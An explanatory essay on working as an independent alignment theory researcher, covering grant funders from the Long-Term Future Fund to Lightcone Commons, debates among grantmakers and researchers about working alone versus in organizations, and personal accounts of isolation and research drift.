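# Doing alignment theory as an independent researcher: advice, evidence and disagreements

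## What independent alignment theorists do and who pays them

Alignment theory is the conceptual and mathematical study of how to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend. Theorists produce definitions, arguments and proofs, while other alignment researchers mostly run experiments on existing models. One branch, agent foundations, asks what goals, optimization and agency are. Jeremy Gillen (2026), in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, describes its aim as new theory for understanding minds. Gillen argues that most engineers can reason precisely about situations they have never seen and design for them. AI developers cannot yet do this for a system that learns, modifies itself and deals with other agents.

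One example of the work is the problem of tiling agents. If an AI system can rewrite its own code or build a successor, researchers want to know under what conditions the properties that made the first version safe will survive in each later version. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) treats this as part of the broader question of when one intelligence can trust another, because he thinks harmful self-modification is fundamentally a lack of self-trust.

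Suppose an agent accepts a successor only if it can prove that the successor's actions will be good, and the successor acts on whatever it proves in the same formal system. The agent then has to prove that everything the system proves is true. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, a system that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" only if it already proves S. A system that could prove this conditional for every S would therefore prove every falsehood too. So a consistent agent of this kind cannot approve a successor that reasons by the same rules, even when nothing is wrong with the successor. Theorists therefore look for weaker or different conditions of trust. Demski wants to use them to find out when AI systems will preserve safety properties in the systems they build, and when people can justifiably trust an AI.

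Tiling is an unusually well-defined problem for this field. Agent foundations is pre-paradigmatic, meaning its researchers do not yet agree on basic concepts, problems or standards of success. Each brings their own concepts for describing the problem and usually has to explain them before anyone else can judge the result. Gillen's team alone is working on how to understand concepts, trust and legitimacy, and better foundations for game theory.

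Alignment theory needs little equipment, and some people do it as independent researchers. They have no employer to set their agenda and usually live on grants or savings. Some are self-employed only on paper and follow a mentor's research program, while others choose their own. John Wentworth, who studies agency, quit his job as a data scientist in late 2018, tried several things, and received his first grant about a year later.

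A university or a company gives its researchers a question, deadlines, colleagues who read drafts, a route to publication, and someone who can end a project. Independent researchers must replace each of these. They find a question by reading and using their own judgment of what matters. They set their own deadlines or work to the end date of a grant. Most get feedback and publish on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, linked public forums where much independent alignment theory appears. They must also decide for themselves when to stop a project, unless the money runs out first.

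### How a grant to an individual works

For years the usual source of that money was the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), part of EA Funds, a group of charitable funds in the effective altruism movement. LTFF ran three application rounds a year until 2021, when Asya Bergal became chair and opened it to applications at any time (Bergal 2023, *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*). EA Funds then considered requests from $1,000 to $500,000, sometimes more, and could keep a grantee's name out of its public reports.

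Wentworth spent about a day on each grant application in 2021 and typically heard back within a month. This followed a longer period of reading, working out a strategy and publishing posts about it, which Wentworth guessed would take a newcomer with a similar background a few months. Grantmakers in a field without shared standards can rarely check a proposal against an accepted list of problems, so the applicant has to make the work legible, meaning that an outsider can judge its value.

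By Bergal's figures, LTFF made 263 grants from 878 applications between March 2022 and March 2023, worth about $9.1 million in total. The average grant was about $35,000, across every kind of project the fund supported. That would support someone for about four months at $100,000 a year, which the fund considered a typical full stipend. Richard Moehn, another independent researcher, had $5,000 a month, and at that rate the average grant would last seven months.

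LTFF's managers mainly judged a grantee's results when the grantee asked for more money. They were willing to renew a grant if the researcher had made strong progress and working independently still looked like the best option. They set a higher bar for renewals than for first grants, because they expected many first grants to fail and did not want to fund those again. Most recipients were never candidates for renewal, because they had asked for money for a one-off project or for upskilling (studying to become able to do research). Some managers also wanted to know why no organization would suit the applicant.

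Independent researchers handle their own tax and insurance, and the costs differ by country. In the United States, a self-employed person pays roughly the combined employer and employee shares of payroll tax, can claim a deduction that employees cannot, and has to buy health insurance. One American calculated around 2021 that staying self-employed left them better off. A researcher in France decided against self-employment because it made it harder to rent a flat, get a loan or qualify for unemployment benefits there. He instead went through a nonprofit that gave him a contract and handled the tax declarations.

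A fiscal host receives a grant on the researcher's behalf, handles the paperwork and keeps a share for overhead, usually less than a university would. The Ronin Institute and Theiss Research have played this role in the United States for scholars in many fields, and IGDORE has done so for some European funders. A host can be useful even where tax rules don't require one, because government agencies generally want to deal with an institution that has managed their grants before, and a charity can give money to another charity more easily than to a private person.

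### From easy money to a closed team

Wentworth expected to earn about $90,000 in 2021, and wrote at the time that the main grantmaker complained of a shortage of good projects. Funding was also available from outside the Long-Term Future Fund. The fund's *December 2021* grant report lists $50,000 for Wentworth's research, which its managers had referred to a private donor to pay. Advice from 2021 on how to become an independent researcher assumes these conditions, which did not last.

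The fund made 34 grants worth about $1.3 million in 2020. In 2022 it made about 250, worth about $10 million, according to Linchuan Zhang (2023) in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*. Most of the people deciding on grants had other jobs, and Bergal put their usual commitment at three to ten hours a week. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and the field lost a major source of money. Applications to LTFF rose, and each decision became harder because applicants had fewer other funders to turn to. From January 2022 to April 2023 the median reply took 29 days but the mean was 54, so some applicants waited far longer than the month Wentworth had described. By September 2023 the fund was also short of money. Zhang reported that managers were holding on to applications that would have met their old standard, in the hope of new donations, and that this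 added to the delay.

In late 2024 LTFF told donors that, as a rule of thumb, $1 million pays for about ten person-years of work. The same sum would support two to five full-time independents if it were split evenly between people changing careers and established researchers outside the AI companies. That is a small number for a whole field, and theorists had to compete with others for those places.

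More competitors appeared the same year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, had focused on agent foundations since 2013 and was the field's best-known employer. At the end of June 2024 it parted with its agent foundations team, which included Scott Garrabrant and Demski. According to MIRI's newsletter that month, this was because Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, had grown increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in time, given how fast AI was advancing. MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a new focus, or keeping it as a separate group with its own restricted funding and MIRI as fiscal host, but decided against both.

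In August 2024, Demski described how the closure had affected him. He had been out of work for a little over a month and had no grant. The discussions that led to the closure, and then the search for jobs and grants, had taken up much of his research time that year. Despite his long record in the field, he had to look for money as a newcomer would. He set up a Patreon page, where readers could pay him directly, but didn't expect it to become his main income. Colleagues inside and outside MIRI had advised him to continue roughly the same research, so the closure reflected a judgment about how much time was left as much as one about the quality of the work.

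In 2026 several of the former colleagues found an employer again. Demski, Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat joined Gillen and Kaarel Hänni on a team at Resolution, an organization that works on automating alignment research. The team plans to recruit more experienced researchers soon, and interns and junior researchers later. Gillen shares some of the pessimism that ended the earlier team, and writes that the work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon.

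### Who pays in late 2026

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) is closing. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), its head, Caleb Parikh, explains that the managers have other work they think more valuable and that many other funders have entered the field since 2017. Parikh also cites the legal difficulty of unusual grants, including grants to individuals, which took disproportionate time and created risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that houses the fund. About $2.8 million of the remaining money will go to existing applicants and other projects under the old managers' direction, and about $0.9 million will go to a successor.

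That successor, the Transformative AI Fund, accepts individuals. EA Funds plans to keep applications always open and expects most grants to be below $150,000, which suits a single researcher. But the fund's stated purpose is a weaker fit for a theorist who plans to keep working alone. Its staff believe the field lacks organizations able to absorb a coming wave of donations, and they want to pay for the first steps of new ones.

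Most of LTFF's remaining money goes through Lightcone Commons. Oliver Habryka, an LTFF manager who also heads the nonprofit that runs LessWrong, launched the platform in 2026. Applicants describe what they are working on, what they would do with funding and who is involved, and provide some logistical details. Individuals qualify, and Lightcone Commons acts as their fiscal host if it judges the work charitable. Its *Apply for funding* warns that people in Russia and India probably cannot receive a grant.

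Habryka expected donors to give $15 million to $25 million in the first round of Lightcone Commons, with further rounds about every three months. Evaluators rank the projects they would fund, and donors choose which evaluators to follow and how much weight to give each. If one donor would give a project up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 in proportion to their budgets, and the second donor pays the remaining $50,000. No participant can veto another's choice. This matters a good deal for theorists because evaluators disagree about whether alignment theory is worth doing at all, and a project needs only one convinced evaluator with enough money behind them. Soares and Yudkowsky were among the first evaluators to sign up. By November 2026, Lightcone Commons had settled its first round and was taking new applications.

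The platform grew out of software built for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which still runs its own rounds using much the same method. In 2026 at least one independent theorist, a former MIRI employee working with Wentworth, was waiting for a decision from that fund.

Researchers can also get smaller grants more quickly. Manifund, a website where people post projects for donors to support, takes proposals from individuals. Its *Find funding fast* (2026) listed a $1 million round by grantmaking.ai and a program of $10,000 grants started by the researcher Leo Gao. Gao had made ten grants by then, mainly for technical safety work, and asked for unusual, ambitious ideas rather than what he called "academia grantspeak". A $10,000 grant covers two months at Moehn's rate.

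Large institutional programs offer less to unaffiliated researchers. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has tended to make AI safety grants in the high hundreds of thousands or low millions of dollars, according to LTFF in 2024, though it has also funded some individuals its staff sought out. The Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute, has £27 million for alignment research, and its partners include the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder. The institute reported more than 800 applications to the first round, from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and announced 60 initial grantees. The fact that it counted applicants by institution suggests the program is built around organizations, so a theorist without one would do well to ask about eligibility before writing a proposal.

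Much of the private money depends on how well the AI industry does. Austin Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the two largest donors listed for Lightcone Commons' first round, are heavily exposed to it. Chen asked people who know the field how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years, and one put the chance at 10% or higher.

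## The case for and against working alone

Experienced people in the field disagree about whether a theorist who can get a grant should use it to work alone. Most of their arguments date from 2020 to 2022, when grants were easier to get and MIRI still employed a team of theorists. They argued mostly in forum posts and comments, drawing on their own experience of doing research or deciding whom to fund.

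### Finding new concepts

*How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (Wentworth, 2021) makes the fullest argument for independence. It begins with the claim that alignment researchers lack both answers and the right frames, meaning the concepts needed to describe the problem. In 2021 alignment was largely a problem that had not happened yet, with a technology nobody had invented, and Wentworth thought that everyone was fundamentally confused about agency. If so, finding good concepts is a central part of the research, and nobody can finish that work before the research starts.

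Wentworth also thinks the field's existing frames are probably inadequate. An organization's agenda depends on somebody's frame, and people who join usually accept its view of which problems matter and which tools to use. Independent researchers can form their own picture of the whole field and choose problems and tools accordingly. Wentworth concludes that alignment and agency are especially well suited to independent research. The argument doesn't apply to people who follow a mentor's program.

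This freedom has a drawback, which Wentworth illustrates with a passage from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn about optics before Newton. Writers on light had no shared beliefs to take for granted, so each rebuilt the subject from its foundations. They had no standard methods or list of phenomena to explain, which left them fairly free to pick the experiments that supported them. But they argued with rival schools about as much as they studied light.

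Alignment theorists are in the same position, and much of what they have to explain to one another rests on intuitions they can't yet formalize. Wentworth considers this explaining necessary for the field because ideas have to spread before a paradigm can form. Researchers also have to explain their work to get paid and to get useful feedback. A theorist in a group has less explaining to do because colleagues already know the frame.

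Another LessWrong user thinks Wentworth has misread Kuhn. In Kuhn's account, an approach becomes a paradigm because it solves a few problems that people in the field already consider acute. Explaining frames to one another does not do this. The user therefore advises researchers to find out which problems people with very different approaches agree on, and to work on those problems with their own concepts. A lone researcher could follow this advice, but would have to pay close attention to other people's judgment from the start.

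Working alone doesn't guarantee new ideas either. Wentworth quotes the alignment researcher Adam Shimi as saying that most people who look for an untried direction end up in the most obvious one, which everyone else has tried. Wentworth recommends using knowledge that others in the field don't have. People with the usual background in programming and machine learning may find that someone else has already had their idea.

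Independent researchers also have an audience to please. One contributor to the Alignment Forum complained that its social dynamics reward people much more for attacking someone else's paradigm than for building a new one, even though the discussion is unusually polite. A theorist who depends on the forum for readers and reputation could easily drift into the kind of dispute Kuhn described.

### Problems that are hard to explain to a funder

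A second argument is about which problems organizations will pay for. *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (TsviBT, 2025) is for people who want to work out how to design artificial general intelligence (AGI) that does what humans would want. TsviBT had worked on this for about a decade and thinks its most important problems "tend to be illegible", so people who choose them can expect less funding, fewer research positions, less mentorship and fewer collaborators. The problems are also much harder.

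TsviBT thinks they are illegible because minds are large and complicated, have interdependent parts, and are in some ways unlike anything researchers know how to think about. A researcher can avoid this difficulty by asking only questions that have a clean experiment or clean mathematics. TsviBT compares that to searching under a streetlight because the light is better there. The result is ordinary science, which TsviBT values but considers too slow to solve alignment.

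TsviBT also warns about deference. Newcomers accept other people's answers to background questions without noticing, and may not examine them until years later, after building a research career on them. This resembles Wentworth's worry about existing agendas, but an independent researcher can defer just as easily as an employee. TsviBT also warns against the opposite mistake of asking what alignment even means in order to avoid learning from people who have thought about it.

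TsviBT thinks that stopping research that makes AI more capable is more important than alignment research, and that increasing human intelligence is a better investment. The post describes its advice as quickly written, outside any consensus, and without evidence or justification. It tells readers to keep a way out and suggests that they also do some work that is more legible than the hard problems.

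If organizations won't hire people to work on these problems, anyone who wants to work on them must do so elsewhere, but grantmakers also have to understand a project before they fund it. According to Wentworth's summary of Oliver Habryka's view in 2021, a successful applicant to the Long-Term Future Fund usually had one of three things: an application that showed a real understanding of the problem and a real strategy, a reference from someone the fund managers trusted, or public writing that showed the same understanding. A theorist who can't convince anyone in one of these ways will need savings, a part-time job, or an unusually trusting donor.

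Full-time grantmakers may find such work especially hard to judge. When the Long-Term Future Fund closed, Caleb Parikh wrote that grantmakers rarely understand an area deeply without many years' experience in it, so they struggle to become convinced of promising ideas that others overlook or consider low status. The fund's successor has a full-time team, which the old fund did not.

An employer can sometimes be more patient than a grantmaker. MIRI's theorists, for example, didn't have to reapply for their salaries every few months. Some institutions also pay for theory now. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, part of the research agenda for its Alignment Project, invites mathematical work on how training affects generalization, including impossibility proofs and ways to predict failure. Learning theory has established standards, so a reviewer can check a proof and judge how much it adds. TsviBT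 is more concerned with questions that lack such standards, such as what values are.

Agent foundations may be open to the same criticism. In the comments, TsviBT compared aligning AGI to reaching the moon with the technology of ancient Greece. In this analogy, most current alignment research is like drawing better sketches of the moon with the naked eye. Most agent foundations research is like mathematicians playing around, which would eventually produce the calculus engineers need to work out a rocket's path, but would take a very long time. TsviBT believes that a better approach exists but doesn't know what it is, and calls this view basically a guess about how to do theory. Even if the guess is right, a theorist who works alone on tidy mathematics may still be choosing problems because they are easy to work on, not because they matter most for alignment.

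### Why grantmakers hesitated

Adam Gleave, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, which paid for independent research, wrote in a public Q&A in December 2020 that people find it hard to do great work independently. He was still open to funding independent researchers, but wanted a compelling case that no organization would suit the applicant. He added that some of his colleagues worried more than he did about bad incentives in established organizations, especially universities, and so were more willing to fund independent work.

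Gleave supported short periods of independent work. Employers tend to avoid applicants who might turn out either very well or very badly, because firing people hurts morale and supervising interns takes time. A grant gives such applicants a chance to produce something, which makes hiring them less risky. Gleave did not want a large fraction of the field to work independently for long, because he saw huge advantages in the structure and mentorship an organization can provide. He said flourishing communities of independent researchers might change his mind. He thought LessWrong and the Alignment Forum helped, but independence still seemed to him much worse than a job, especially for anyone who might later want a conventional career.

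Linda Linsefors, who was helping to build such communities, replied that there weren't enough jobs, and that entry-level positions in AI safety were so competitive that a rejection was weak evidence that the applicant couldn't have done the work. Asya Bergal agreed, and said this was one reason she was excited about funding independent researchers. Gleave largely agreed too, having seen AI PhD programs reject people he was sure would have got in a few years earlier, but he preferred to help organizations grow faster.

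The new fund at EA Funds comes close to Gleave's remedy. It pays for the first steps of new organizations, a stage when $25,000 often determines whether a pilot project happens. This may not help theorists much, because nothing ensures that the new organizations will want theory. Theorists could more easily meet Gleave's condition after MIRI closed its team.

Linsefors also pointed out that the people who started the first AI safety organizations had no mentors in AI safety. She saw an organization as a lasting collaboration between formerly independent researchers, and thought that independent researchers in 2020 had more support than those founders did. The example shows that mentorship isn't strictly necessary. But we hear about the founders because they succeeded, and nobody has counted the people who tried to work alone and failed. Several later founders also had employers first, including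 the former OpenAI staff who started Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center.

Soon after FTX collapsed, a researcher at another alignment organization attributed the lack of jobs to a lack of senior people who could lead new groups. This researcher doubted that juniors would become senior by working alone, and knew of no other field that expected them to. Another commenter replied with the example of Einstein, who published his most famous papers in 1905 while working at a patent office, and argued that working alone is probably easier before a field has a paradigm than after. Most people who work alone will produce nothing useful, but a few great successes could make up for that. This may be a good reason for a donor to fund many independent researchers, but it is a weaker reason for any one person to become one, because that person bears most of the consequences of failing.

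The same dispute came up again in June 2021, in the comments on *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime! (LTFF & EAIF only)* (Vollmer, 2021). A critic, xccf, accused the fund's managers of being skeptical of independent researchers. Habryka, one of those managers, denied it and said that almost no other funder he knew of had supported as many. He expected many great things to come from independent research, but he also called it "a pretty big trap" for certain people, who would waste a lot of their ability and might have bad experiences. Vollmer, then head of EA Funds, thought that the fund's highest-rated grant ever had gone to independent research. He still wanted to avoid paying people to work alone when they might do much better in an organization, because he considered independent research psychologically and intellectually hard.

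The critic found this paternalistic, arguing that applicants know their own personality, interests and options far better than a busy grantmaker, and that people who want money rarely tell a grantmaker they disagree. The critic also mentioned a survey in which almost 80% of scientists funded by Fast Grants, another funder, said they would make major changes to their research if funders relaxed their spending rules. Vollmer replied that the survey was about grants from the US National Institutes of Health and showed little about EA Funds. Applicants do know themselves better, but someone who has never worked alone may not know how they would cope, while a grantmaker has seen other people try.

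The critic's main evidence had appeared two days earlier. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) checked the outcomes of 23 grants, together worth about $804,000, at least two years after the fund made them. He compared each outcome with the grant's stated purpose, or with something similarly valuable if the plan had changed.

| Result | Grants | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|
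| Better than expected | 6 | 22% |
| As good as expected | 5 | 18% |
| Not as good as hoped | 3 | 10% |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | 13% |
| Very little information | 6 | 36% |

In Sempere's sample of grantees, individuals did better than organizations, though there were few organizations. Most of the individuals who did research had clearly done well. The sample also included a YouTube channel and a community center in Moscow, so it did not test alignment theory work specifically. Grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied for did significantly better than the others. Sempere relied on quick online searches, left out five grants because of possible conflicts of interest, and could not know how the same people would have done in jobs.

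The six grants with very little information make the review especially hard to apply to theory. When Sempere followed up on some of the grantees with little presence online, he found that some had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to assess. If TsviBT is right that the most important problems are illegible, some of the best theoretical work would end up in this group. The review is therefore decent evidence against the idea that independent grantees usually fail, but it provides little evidence about theorists.

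### Independent research or a PhD

For someone who can't find a job in the field, the usual alternative is a PhD. The critic argued that a PhD can also waste people's ability and give them bad experiences, and that it takes five to ten times as long as a period of independent research. The critic concluded that a grantmaker who hesitates to fund independent research should hesitate much more to fund graduate school. Habryka said he did, and that he believed the fund paid for many more independent researchers than graduate students. But he didn't think the risk rises in proportion to the time, because many people quit a PhD that doesn't suit them. The critic then suggested telling independent grantees that they could also stop early and return the remaining money. Habryka thought the fund had already done this a few times.

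A PhD does offer some protection if the research goes badly. The researcher who worried about the lack of senior people pointed out that a mediocre PhD still leads to a title, while two years of independent work with little to show for it looks bad on a CV. This matters most to people who may leave the field. A title matters less to grantmakers who read a theorist's posts.

Supervision in a PhD program may be less useful than it sounds. Linsefors described a student working on AI safety in an ordinary PhD program as a sort of independent researcher, since the people around them work on something else. One seventh-year student with vague hopes of joining the field warned that programs soon narrow toward a thesis, and didn't expect their own to be useful for alignment. The student recommended treating only the first couple of years as preparation and doing alignment research after that. Another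 commenter suggested finding a supervisor outside the field who is happy for the student to work on alignment and whose own research provides useful tools. Wentworth never went to graduate school, but thinks newcomers probably need an education at that level, with or without the degree.

### Hobbhahn's paradox

*Some advice on independent research* (Hobbhahn, 2022), by a PhD student who also did independent research, explains that people who work alone must be able to set an agenda, do the research, discipline themselves, and find and correct their own mistakes. Institutions often want to hire people who can do all this. People who can't do it yet will probably do poor or inefficient work alone, unless they have a mentor or are especially talented. So it seems that hardly anyone should work independently. In a PhD or a company, mentors help people acquire these skills, but independent researchers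 have to arrange that help themselves.

Hobbhahn thinks that independent research makes sense in many situations despite this, and gives five examples:

- Someone with research experience takes on a side project, or works independently between two positions. Hobbhahn had done such research alongside his PhD for about a year, and was about to take six months off to do it full time.
- No existing group gives priority to the person's agenda, but a funder finds it convincing. Hobbhahn's example is Wentworth. He expects such people to start mentoring others sooner or later, because a new agenda that deserves funding probably deserves more than one researcher.
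- The person doesn't want a full-time job, perhaps because of family or other commitments.
- Existing institutions have too few positions. Hobbhahn hoped this would be temporary.
- The person prefers independence for another reason, such as flexibility, freedom to choose the research, or living in a particular place.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, fits the last case. He commented under the post that he had worked independently because he didn't want to move to another city, and few if any of the organizations that might have hired him accepted remote workers.

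For alignment theorists, an agenda that no group wants is more than a minor exception to the paradox, which holds only if institutions can recognize a good agenda and want someone to pursue it. In a pre-paradigmatic field, they may fail to recognize it, or they may decide, as MIRI's leaders did, that the work will take too long. Some people who could set a good agenda therefore have nobody to hire them for it.

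Beginners who can't yet evaluate their own work are worse off in a field without agreed standards, because they have fewer accepted results to compare it with. People who ask Hobbhahn about independent research often realize during the conversation that they would rather upskill by understanding and replicating existing work. One commenter agreed, having tried to do original work right away without enough background to know what was new.

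Wentworth would probably mostly agree about beginners, since his post was mostly for people who already had the technical skills. He also expects them to answer the Hamming questions (what are the field's most important problems, and how will the applicant solve them?). But he is more willing to let people find out by trying, and advises anyone with a broad technical background to attempt the problem and see how it goes.

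Hobbhahn concludes that independence can work well if researchers deliberately build the structure that a job would have given them. Some people excel at it and others get almost nothing out of it, and he thinks most could do better by being more active. He says they should get a more senior person's opinion on the plan early, look for collaborators, apply to research programs and commit to publishing what they find. They also have to produce their own evidence of what they have learned, because nobody will give them a certificate. He worries that the field will recommend independence to everyone it can't employ, and that some of them will have a bad time and leave.

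This advice can be hard for beginners to follow, because building such a structure takes initiative and self-discipline, which are among the skills they may lack according to the paradox. A research program or a regular collaborator can help more than a private plan, because another person will notice when the researcher stops. People who can't arrange either should take Habryka's warning about a trap seriously.

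### What outside structure does to theory

None of these writers recommends working without criticism. Wentworth tells newcomers to publish their reasoning and ask experienced researchers directly for feedback. TsviBT wants people to keep attacking their own proposals until they understand why those proposals can't work. He also encourages mentors to give firm but very abstract advice, so that students still find their own way of thinking. The writers disagree about how much other people should influence which questions a theorist works on and what counts as progress.

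Gleave and Hobbhahn mostly favor outside structure. Supervisors teach skills that people rarely pick up alone, and they can urge a researcher to drop a failing project before it takes another year. TsviBT and Wentworth worry that the same influence will push theorists toward work that is easy to judge, because supervisors know their own frame best and employers have to justify their spending to donors. Theorists may also push themselves toward such work. TsviBT warns them to notice when they secretly hope an idea is good because it would bring collaborators, recognition or funding.

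Criticism from colleagues and selection by committees probably affect research in different ways. A colleague who finds an error in a proof improves the work, whatever its subject. A committee that prefers projects with quick, checkable results will favor some subjects over others, even if its members are careful and fair. A theorist could therefore accept a great deal of criticism and still choose what to work on, though that is hard when the critics also decide on the next grant.

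To find out which effect is stronger, someone would have to follow similar theorists inside and outside organizations for several years and compare what they produced. No one in this dispute cites such a study. The people judging the work would also have to agree on what counts as good alignment theory, and researchers in the field do not yet agree on that.

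## What independent researchers report about isolation and drift

People who have done alignment research alone describe two problems, isolation and drift. Isolation means having nobody to talk to about the work, which also leaves researchers unsure how good they are at it. Drift is a gradual change in what a researcher works on, or in the standards they apply, that nobody else questions. Isolation makes drift harder to notice, but a lone theorist can stay on one well-chosen question for years, and a whole team can drift from its question together.

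Most of the evidence comes from only a few blog posts in which researchers look back on their own work. Several of these researchers mainly wrote software or ran experiments, so not all of their problems apply to theory.

### Four years in southern Japan

Richard Moehn spent four years trying to become an alignment researcher while living in Kagoshima, far from where most of the field works. In *I'm leaving AI alignment*, Moehn (2020) describes what he did and why he thought it had failed.

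He started in April 2016 as a research student at Kagoshima University, with a bachelor's degree in computer science. He experimented with interrupting reinforcement learners, AI systems that learn from rewards, and spent a lot of time trying to get a job or internship at an alignment organization. In 2017 he took part-time work and began programming a planning algorithm, hoping it would persuade a nonprofit to hire him. In 2018 Ought, a research organization, rejected his application, but he improved one of its programs anyway.

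At the end of that year Moehn left his part-time job. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, paid for nine months of Moehn's work between January 2019 and January 2020. Moehn first wrote his own version of the kind of program Ought had been building. From June 2019 he read several series of posts on the Alignment Forum, defined 23 possible research projects and chose one. He then studied the basics of machine learning for the third time and ran experiments.

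When Christiano's money ran out, the Long-Term Future Fund and a second fund rejected his applications. AI Safety Camp, a program in which small teams work on a project for a few weeks, accepted him and chose his proposal for one of its teams. But he couldn't find money to cover his living expenses during the camp, and on March 12, 2020, he announced that he was leaving the field.

Moehn thought he had needed money, time, results and relationships, and that each depended on the others. Money bought time for study and research. To get more money, he needed either results good enough to convince Christiano or relationships with people who could vouch for him to the fund managers, and he had neither. He lived in Kagoshima, where he didn't meet alignment researchers in daily life, and he didn't want to move because of his family. He missed the best summer schools and conferences and felt he couldn't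 afford the others. In the second half of 2019 he started a public calendar of alignment events and a remote writing group, but by then he had been trying for more than three years.

Moehn also missed the clear signals he got from programming, where he could tell when software worked. Research always left him doubting that it was useful. He thought more feedback might have helped, but getting it would again have taken time and relationships. In the comments on *I'm leaving AI alignment*, Linda Linsefors asked what would have made a difference. Moehn replied that he wished he'd had a patient mentor at the beginning of 2016, with time for a weekly video call. The mentor would have had to decide how the meetings worked, because Moehn wouldn't have known what structure was good. He still didn't know how to find such a person.

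Moehn added dated notes to the post as he changed his mind about what had gone wrong. Two weeks after publishing it, he decided that his biggest strategic mistake was trying to produce results and get hired from the start, when he should have spent 2016 to 2018 studying machine learning. In December 2020 he wrote that doing projects might have been fine if they had all been in one area, so that each built on the last. He also wondered whether he should have chosen programming language theory, which already interested him, over machine learning, which had seemed more relevant. In May 2021 he added that staying in one area would have let him keep building relationships with the researchers there.

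These explanations partly conflict, and Moehn could not test any of them. His record of what he did and whom he didn't know is better evidence than his theories about the cause. Most of his projects were software, so his case is more relevant to independent research in general than to theory. He suspected that he was not made for reading research articles and working on theory at all.

Linsefors, who had just begun interviewing people in similar positions, made what she called a wild guess that most would quit after a few years unless somebody created better support. Quitting isn't always final. Another commenter gave up on alignment research around 2005, worked as a software engineer, and took it up again in 2017 as a serious hobby. Moehn himself found a software job and within a year was coordinating applications for a later AI Safety Camp.

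### A four-week project that filled a year

Alex Altair felt better supported than Moehn, both financially and by the community, but still got almost no feedback. *My first year in AI alignment* is Altair's review of 2022. Altair began that year planning to return to software engineering. For the final project of an introductory course on AI safety, Altair chose an ambitious goal: to work out what optimization is in four weeks. In agent foundations, optimization roughly means a system pushing the world toward a small set of outcomes. The project combined two earlier accounts of the idea with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object, and Altair wanted to write out all the equations.

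The four weeks went well, so Altair carried on, alternating between writing up old material and doing new research. By December the planned series of posts still needed several more months. Altair considered publishing a shorter version, and tried applying the material to other alignment problems to see whether it helped. The results were inconclusive, which Altair counted as evidence against the project, but he hadn't decided how much more effort to put into it.

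Altair had no research partner, mentor or student during the year, and nobody to talk to regularly about the work. In the post, Altair calls this "an ongoing failure of mine" and lists the likely consequences, such as missing quick checks on ideas and not hearing about opportunities. To cope with a lifelong attention problem, Altair paid graduate students to sit nearby and do their own work, and spent about a fifth of the time explaining problems aloud to them. This added hours of research but didn't replace a colleague who knew the field.

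When Altair explained the optimization work to other people, nobody suggested that the ideas were fundamentally wrong, but nobody wanted to use them in their own research either. Listeners mostly answered "huh, neat" and perhaps asked a question. People might respond this way to a good idea that nobody needs yet, but they might also be polite and have learned nothing new.

Altair had not proved a theorem that year and couldn't tell whether to spend half a year on mathematics textbooks. In the morning, Altair almost never had a clear reason to choose one task over another. Altair took the lack of theorems and praise as only weak evidence of being bad at research, because people in the field kept saying that research is hard and that nobody should expect quick results.

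Publishing the review brought Altair some of the missing feedback. Readers commented that they were eager for more of the optimization posts. One was already attempting a similar synthesis and expected it to be worse than Altair's. Altair replied that this helped in judging how valuable the work might be. Altair learned that the two were duplicating effort only by writing publicly about a year of uncertainty.

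By early 2025, Altair had been doing research for three years and led a small group called Dovetail, but was still unsure of being good at the work. The group's *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* lists evidence on both sides. Altair kept getting invited to conferences, could keep up in technical conversations, and was making good progress studying graduate mathematics alone. But Altair couldn't follow four people's technical projects at once, and wrote that "in 3 years of research I have not produced a result." Altair had published explanations of other ideas in that time, but evidently didn't count them as results. A grant from LTFF and several people's decisions to join the group were encouraging, but Altair had seen others repeatedly attract money and followers without making good use of them.

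The remark was about Altair's own research, and members of the group have since reported some research. *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion*, from early 2026, lists a talk by Santiago Cifuentes on extending a theorem about when capable agents must contain a model of the world. The original theorem did not cover agents that act partly at random or see only part of their environment.

It is also hard to say whether three years without a result is a bad sign in this field. In a LessWrong discussion about who should do pre-paradigmatic work, one commenter argued that many great scientists had nothing publishable on their main question for years. Einstein took about ten years to get from his first inkling of special relativity to the finished theory, and nearly gave up many times. Another commenter replied that such examples suffer from survivorship bias, since plenty of people may have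 been just as obsessed with the wrong thing. A third noted that Einstein sent more than 14,500 letters in his lifetime and Darwin at least 7,591. Nobody in the discussion knew how many of the letters were technical, but they are a reason to doubt that researchers who go years without results have to work in isolation.

### Working near other people

A researcher who tried independent alignment work for two months in 2023, on a grant from LTFF, spent the first month at home and the second at a desk in a local effective altruism office. The researcher thought the move made a lot of difference, because having people nearby made it easier to take breaks, complain when stuck, and get quick comments on the work.

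The same researcher loved the freedom but found it hard to decide when to change direction, or whether to finish an old project before starting a new one. Nobody could say whether a day's work had been enough. Taking a holiday could make the researcher feel guilty about wasting charitable money. After the first month the researcher applied for another grant, didn't get it, and signed up to deliver food while looking for more funding.

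Two months of one person's experience isn't enough to separate the effect of the office from that of getting used to the work. The researcher was also trying several subfields for a week or two each and running experiments, which provide some feedback themselves. Another independent researcher, in London, had a difficulty closer to Altair's. After nine months of study and a few months of research, this person found it hard to improve without comments from more experienced people. Their ideas developed so slowly that they had trouble knowing whether to stay with one or try something else.

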